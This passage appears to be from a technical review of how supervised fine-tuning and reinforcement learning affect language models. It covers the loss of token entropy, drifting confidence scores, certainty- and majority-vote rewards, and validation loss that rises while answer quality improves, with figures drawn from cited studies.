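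*PriFT* (2026) examined an existing fine-tuning method that reweights each token by the probability the model assigns to it, which reinforces predictions that were already likely. The method left a large share of tokens with almost no entropy. It did well when the model had few attempts, but its results levelled off sooner than those of other methods as attempts increased.

### Confidence scores from epoch to epoch

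Users may also want a confidence score for a single answer, to decide whether to trust it. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 such scores on six models and three tasks (translation, question answering and school mathematics), with up to ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning. Some scores use token probabilities, and others measure how much repeated answers agree.

The study judged each score by how well it ranked answers by quality, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Fine-tuning worsened the ranking in 112 of the 216 combinations and improved it in 104, but this even split is probably misleading. For every model and task, the ranking results for average token probability and average token entropy changed by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions, such as +0.626 and −0.638. High probability normally goes with low entropy, so we would expect this result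 if the researchers had treated high entropy as a sign of confidence. Fine-tuning made average token probability a better guide to quality in 13 of 18 cases.

The effect of further epochs is also less clear than the totals suggest. The ranking worsened between the first and last epochs in 110 combinations, but only two of these changes were statistically significant. Still, one score dropped by 0.29 in a single epoch.

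A ranking does not change if confidence rises equally for every answer, so the study also tracked individual answers. From one epoch to the next, average token probability rose for 51% to 68% of them, depending on the model and task, often without any improvement in the answer. The clearest case was Llama 3.1-8B on question answering, where 51% of answers gained confidence but lost quality between the first epoch and the end of training, while 12% did the reverse. Confidence scores based on agreement between repeated answers tended to be too low instead.

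### Rewarding a model for being certain

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write those that earned a high reward. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is right, but some researchers have rewarded certainty instead, which requires no labels. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the negative of the average token entropy as the only reward.

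Rewarding a model for its own certainty can work for a while, because its confident answers are more often right than its hesitant ones. But training can raise confidence in wrong answers just as easily. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared a model rewarded for certainty with one rewarded for correct programs, using eight answers to each problem after 105 training steps. Rewarding certainty had raised confidence in both right and wrong programs, so the confidence gap between them shrank and certainty became a poorer reward.

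In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on cybersecurity questions and measured an error score on the top 20%, 10% and 5% of its answers by confidence. If confidence is a good guide to correctness, the score should fall as the selection narrows to the most confident answers.

| Training | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
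| None (original model) | 51.2 | 60.4 | 65.0 |
| Reward for certainty | 24.9 | 25.4 | 28.3 |
| Reward for certainty, anchored to checked reasoning | 17.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

Rewarding certainty cut the error score to less than half the original model's, but the most confident answers were still the least reliable of the three groups. The anchored method also trains on a small set of verified reasoning examples, and gives them more weight when the model's own reasoning does not build support for its answer. The top 5% contains only 25 questions, so the values in the last column are uncertain.

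Another way to train without labels is to sample many answers to a question and reward those that match the most common one. At the start of one such run, described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the most common answer was right for 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This is because a wrong answer rarely matches the most common one when the model's answers vary, so most wrong answers correctly earn no reward. We expect the rewards to become less accurate as the model becomes confident and repeats the same mistake. In another run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

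*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether the wrong majority answers caused the decline. Training on all majority answers improved the model and then quickly made it worse, but removing the wrong ones kept its performance stable. Of the results in this section, this is the closest to an image network fitting false labels, except that the model produces the false labels itself.

### Entropy loss in reinforcement learning

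Entropy also falls when the rewards are correct. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and programming, rewarding answers that passed an automatic check. Average token entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept declining toward zero. On average, 73% of the entropy drop and 76% of the gain in validation performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

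Validation performance R and entropy H closely followed

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy the formula gives b − a, which the group interprets as a ceiling on performance. For one family of models, they fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. They note that other researchers have seen different entropy patterns, so the formula may not hold everywhere.

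An example with two answers, which the model gives with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, shows why entropy falls. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In the simplest form of the algorithm, the expected change in an answer's logit is proportional to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's average reward.

| | Change in the likelier answer's logit | Change in the other's logit | Entropy |
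|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier answer is right | 0.8 × 0.2 = +0.16 | 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 | Falls |
| Less likely answer is right | 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 | 0.2 × 0.8 = +0.16 | Rises |

A model whose preferred answers are mostly right loses entropy as it learns. Cui and colleagues found that this effect was stronger on easier problems.

This differs from overfitting to labels because the model has no fixed answer to copy, and any answer that passes the check earns the reward. In these runs, entropy fell fastest while validation performance was improving fastest, and performance then levelled off instead of collapsing. How fast entropy falls also depends on the algorithm's settings. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work that identified three main factors: the limit on how far each update can change a probability, the number of updates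 on old answers, and the variety of the training data.

When entropy is low, the model stops sampling alternatives, so training can no longer find and reinforce better ones. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as higher pass@1 but lower pass@k, the same trade-off that Chen and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning. The remaining uncertainty can also be useful. According to *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however".

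However, keeping entropy high is not enough to improve a model. When Cui and colleagues added a reward for entropy, small rewards had little effect and a large one made entropy grow uncontrollably. An intermediate reward kept entropy steady but gave no better results than the other settings. A penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilised entropy but worsened performance. Performance improved when they restrained only the tokens that contributed most to the decline in entropy, at most 0.2% of all tokens. Average scores on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with seven billion weights, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion.

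Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains models to do long research tasks, therefore counts a fall in entropy as a collapse only if entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped improving. After a collapse, training returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes with a stronger reward for entropy and a lower learning rate.

Supervised fine-tuning can remove diversity before reinforcement learning begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how varied a model's answers were in meaning. After supervised training on reasoning examples, the model kept 36% of its original diversity on school mathematics, where it was right 92% of the time, and 54% on harder geometry problems, where it was right half the time. A model that skipped supervised fine-tuning and was trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly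 all its diversity in creative writing, which its training did not reward.

### Higher validation loss, better answers

A language model's answers can improve during fine-tuning even as its validation loss rises, just as an image classifier can make fewer errors while its validation loss rises. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on answers written by people. Validation loss rose after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both human preference ratings and the scores of a model trained to predict those ratings. OpenAI therefore chose its final models by their predicted ratings instead of their validation loss.

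O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar split in newer models. They trained two models with eight billion weights on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, for one, two, four or eight epochs. Validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. An automatic judge rated the answers after eight epochs at least as good as before. Its ratings are not fully independent evidence, because the researchers had refined the training answers until they passed the same evaluation.

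Longer training did make models worse at following general instructions, which the judge did not detect. In one case, a model correctly followed 73% of a separate set of such instructions after two epochs but only 34% after eight. Overconfidence may not be the cause. In a single comparison, two models trained for eight epochs with different learning-rate schedules had similar validation losses, 0.13 and 0.14, but the first followed 15% of the instructions and the second 39%.

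Repeating training data can even help a model reason. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models trained on long worked solutions for the same number of updates. Many passes over a small set gave substantially better results than fewer passes over a larger one, although the models memorised more. The paper does not establish why repetition helped.

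Validation loss may be a better guide when a model gets many attempts. If the right answer has a probability of 0.01, it will appear at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time. If overconfidence lowers that probability to 0.0001, it will appear only 3% of the time, and the loss on that answer doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The change would hardly be noticeable with a single attempt, since the answer was unlikely to appear in either case. In a test on programming problems, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) measured validation losses of 0.409, 0.389, 0.444 and 0.501 after epochs 1, 2, 3 and 5. Epoch 2, which had the lowest loss, was also among the best for pass@100.
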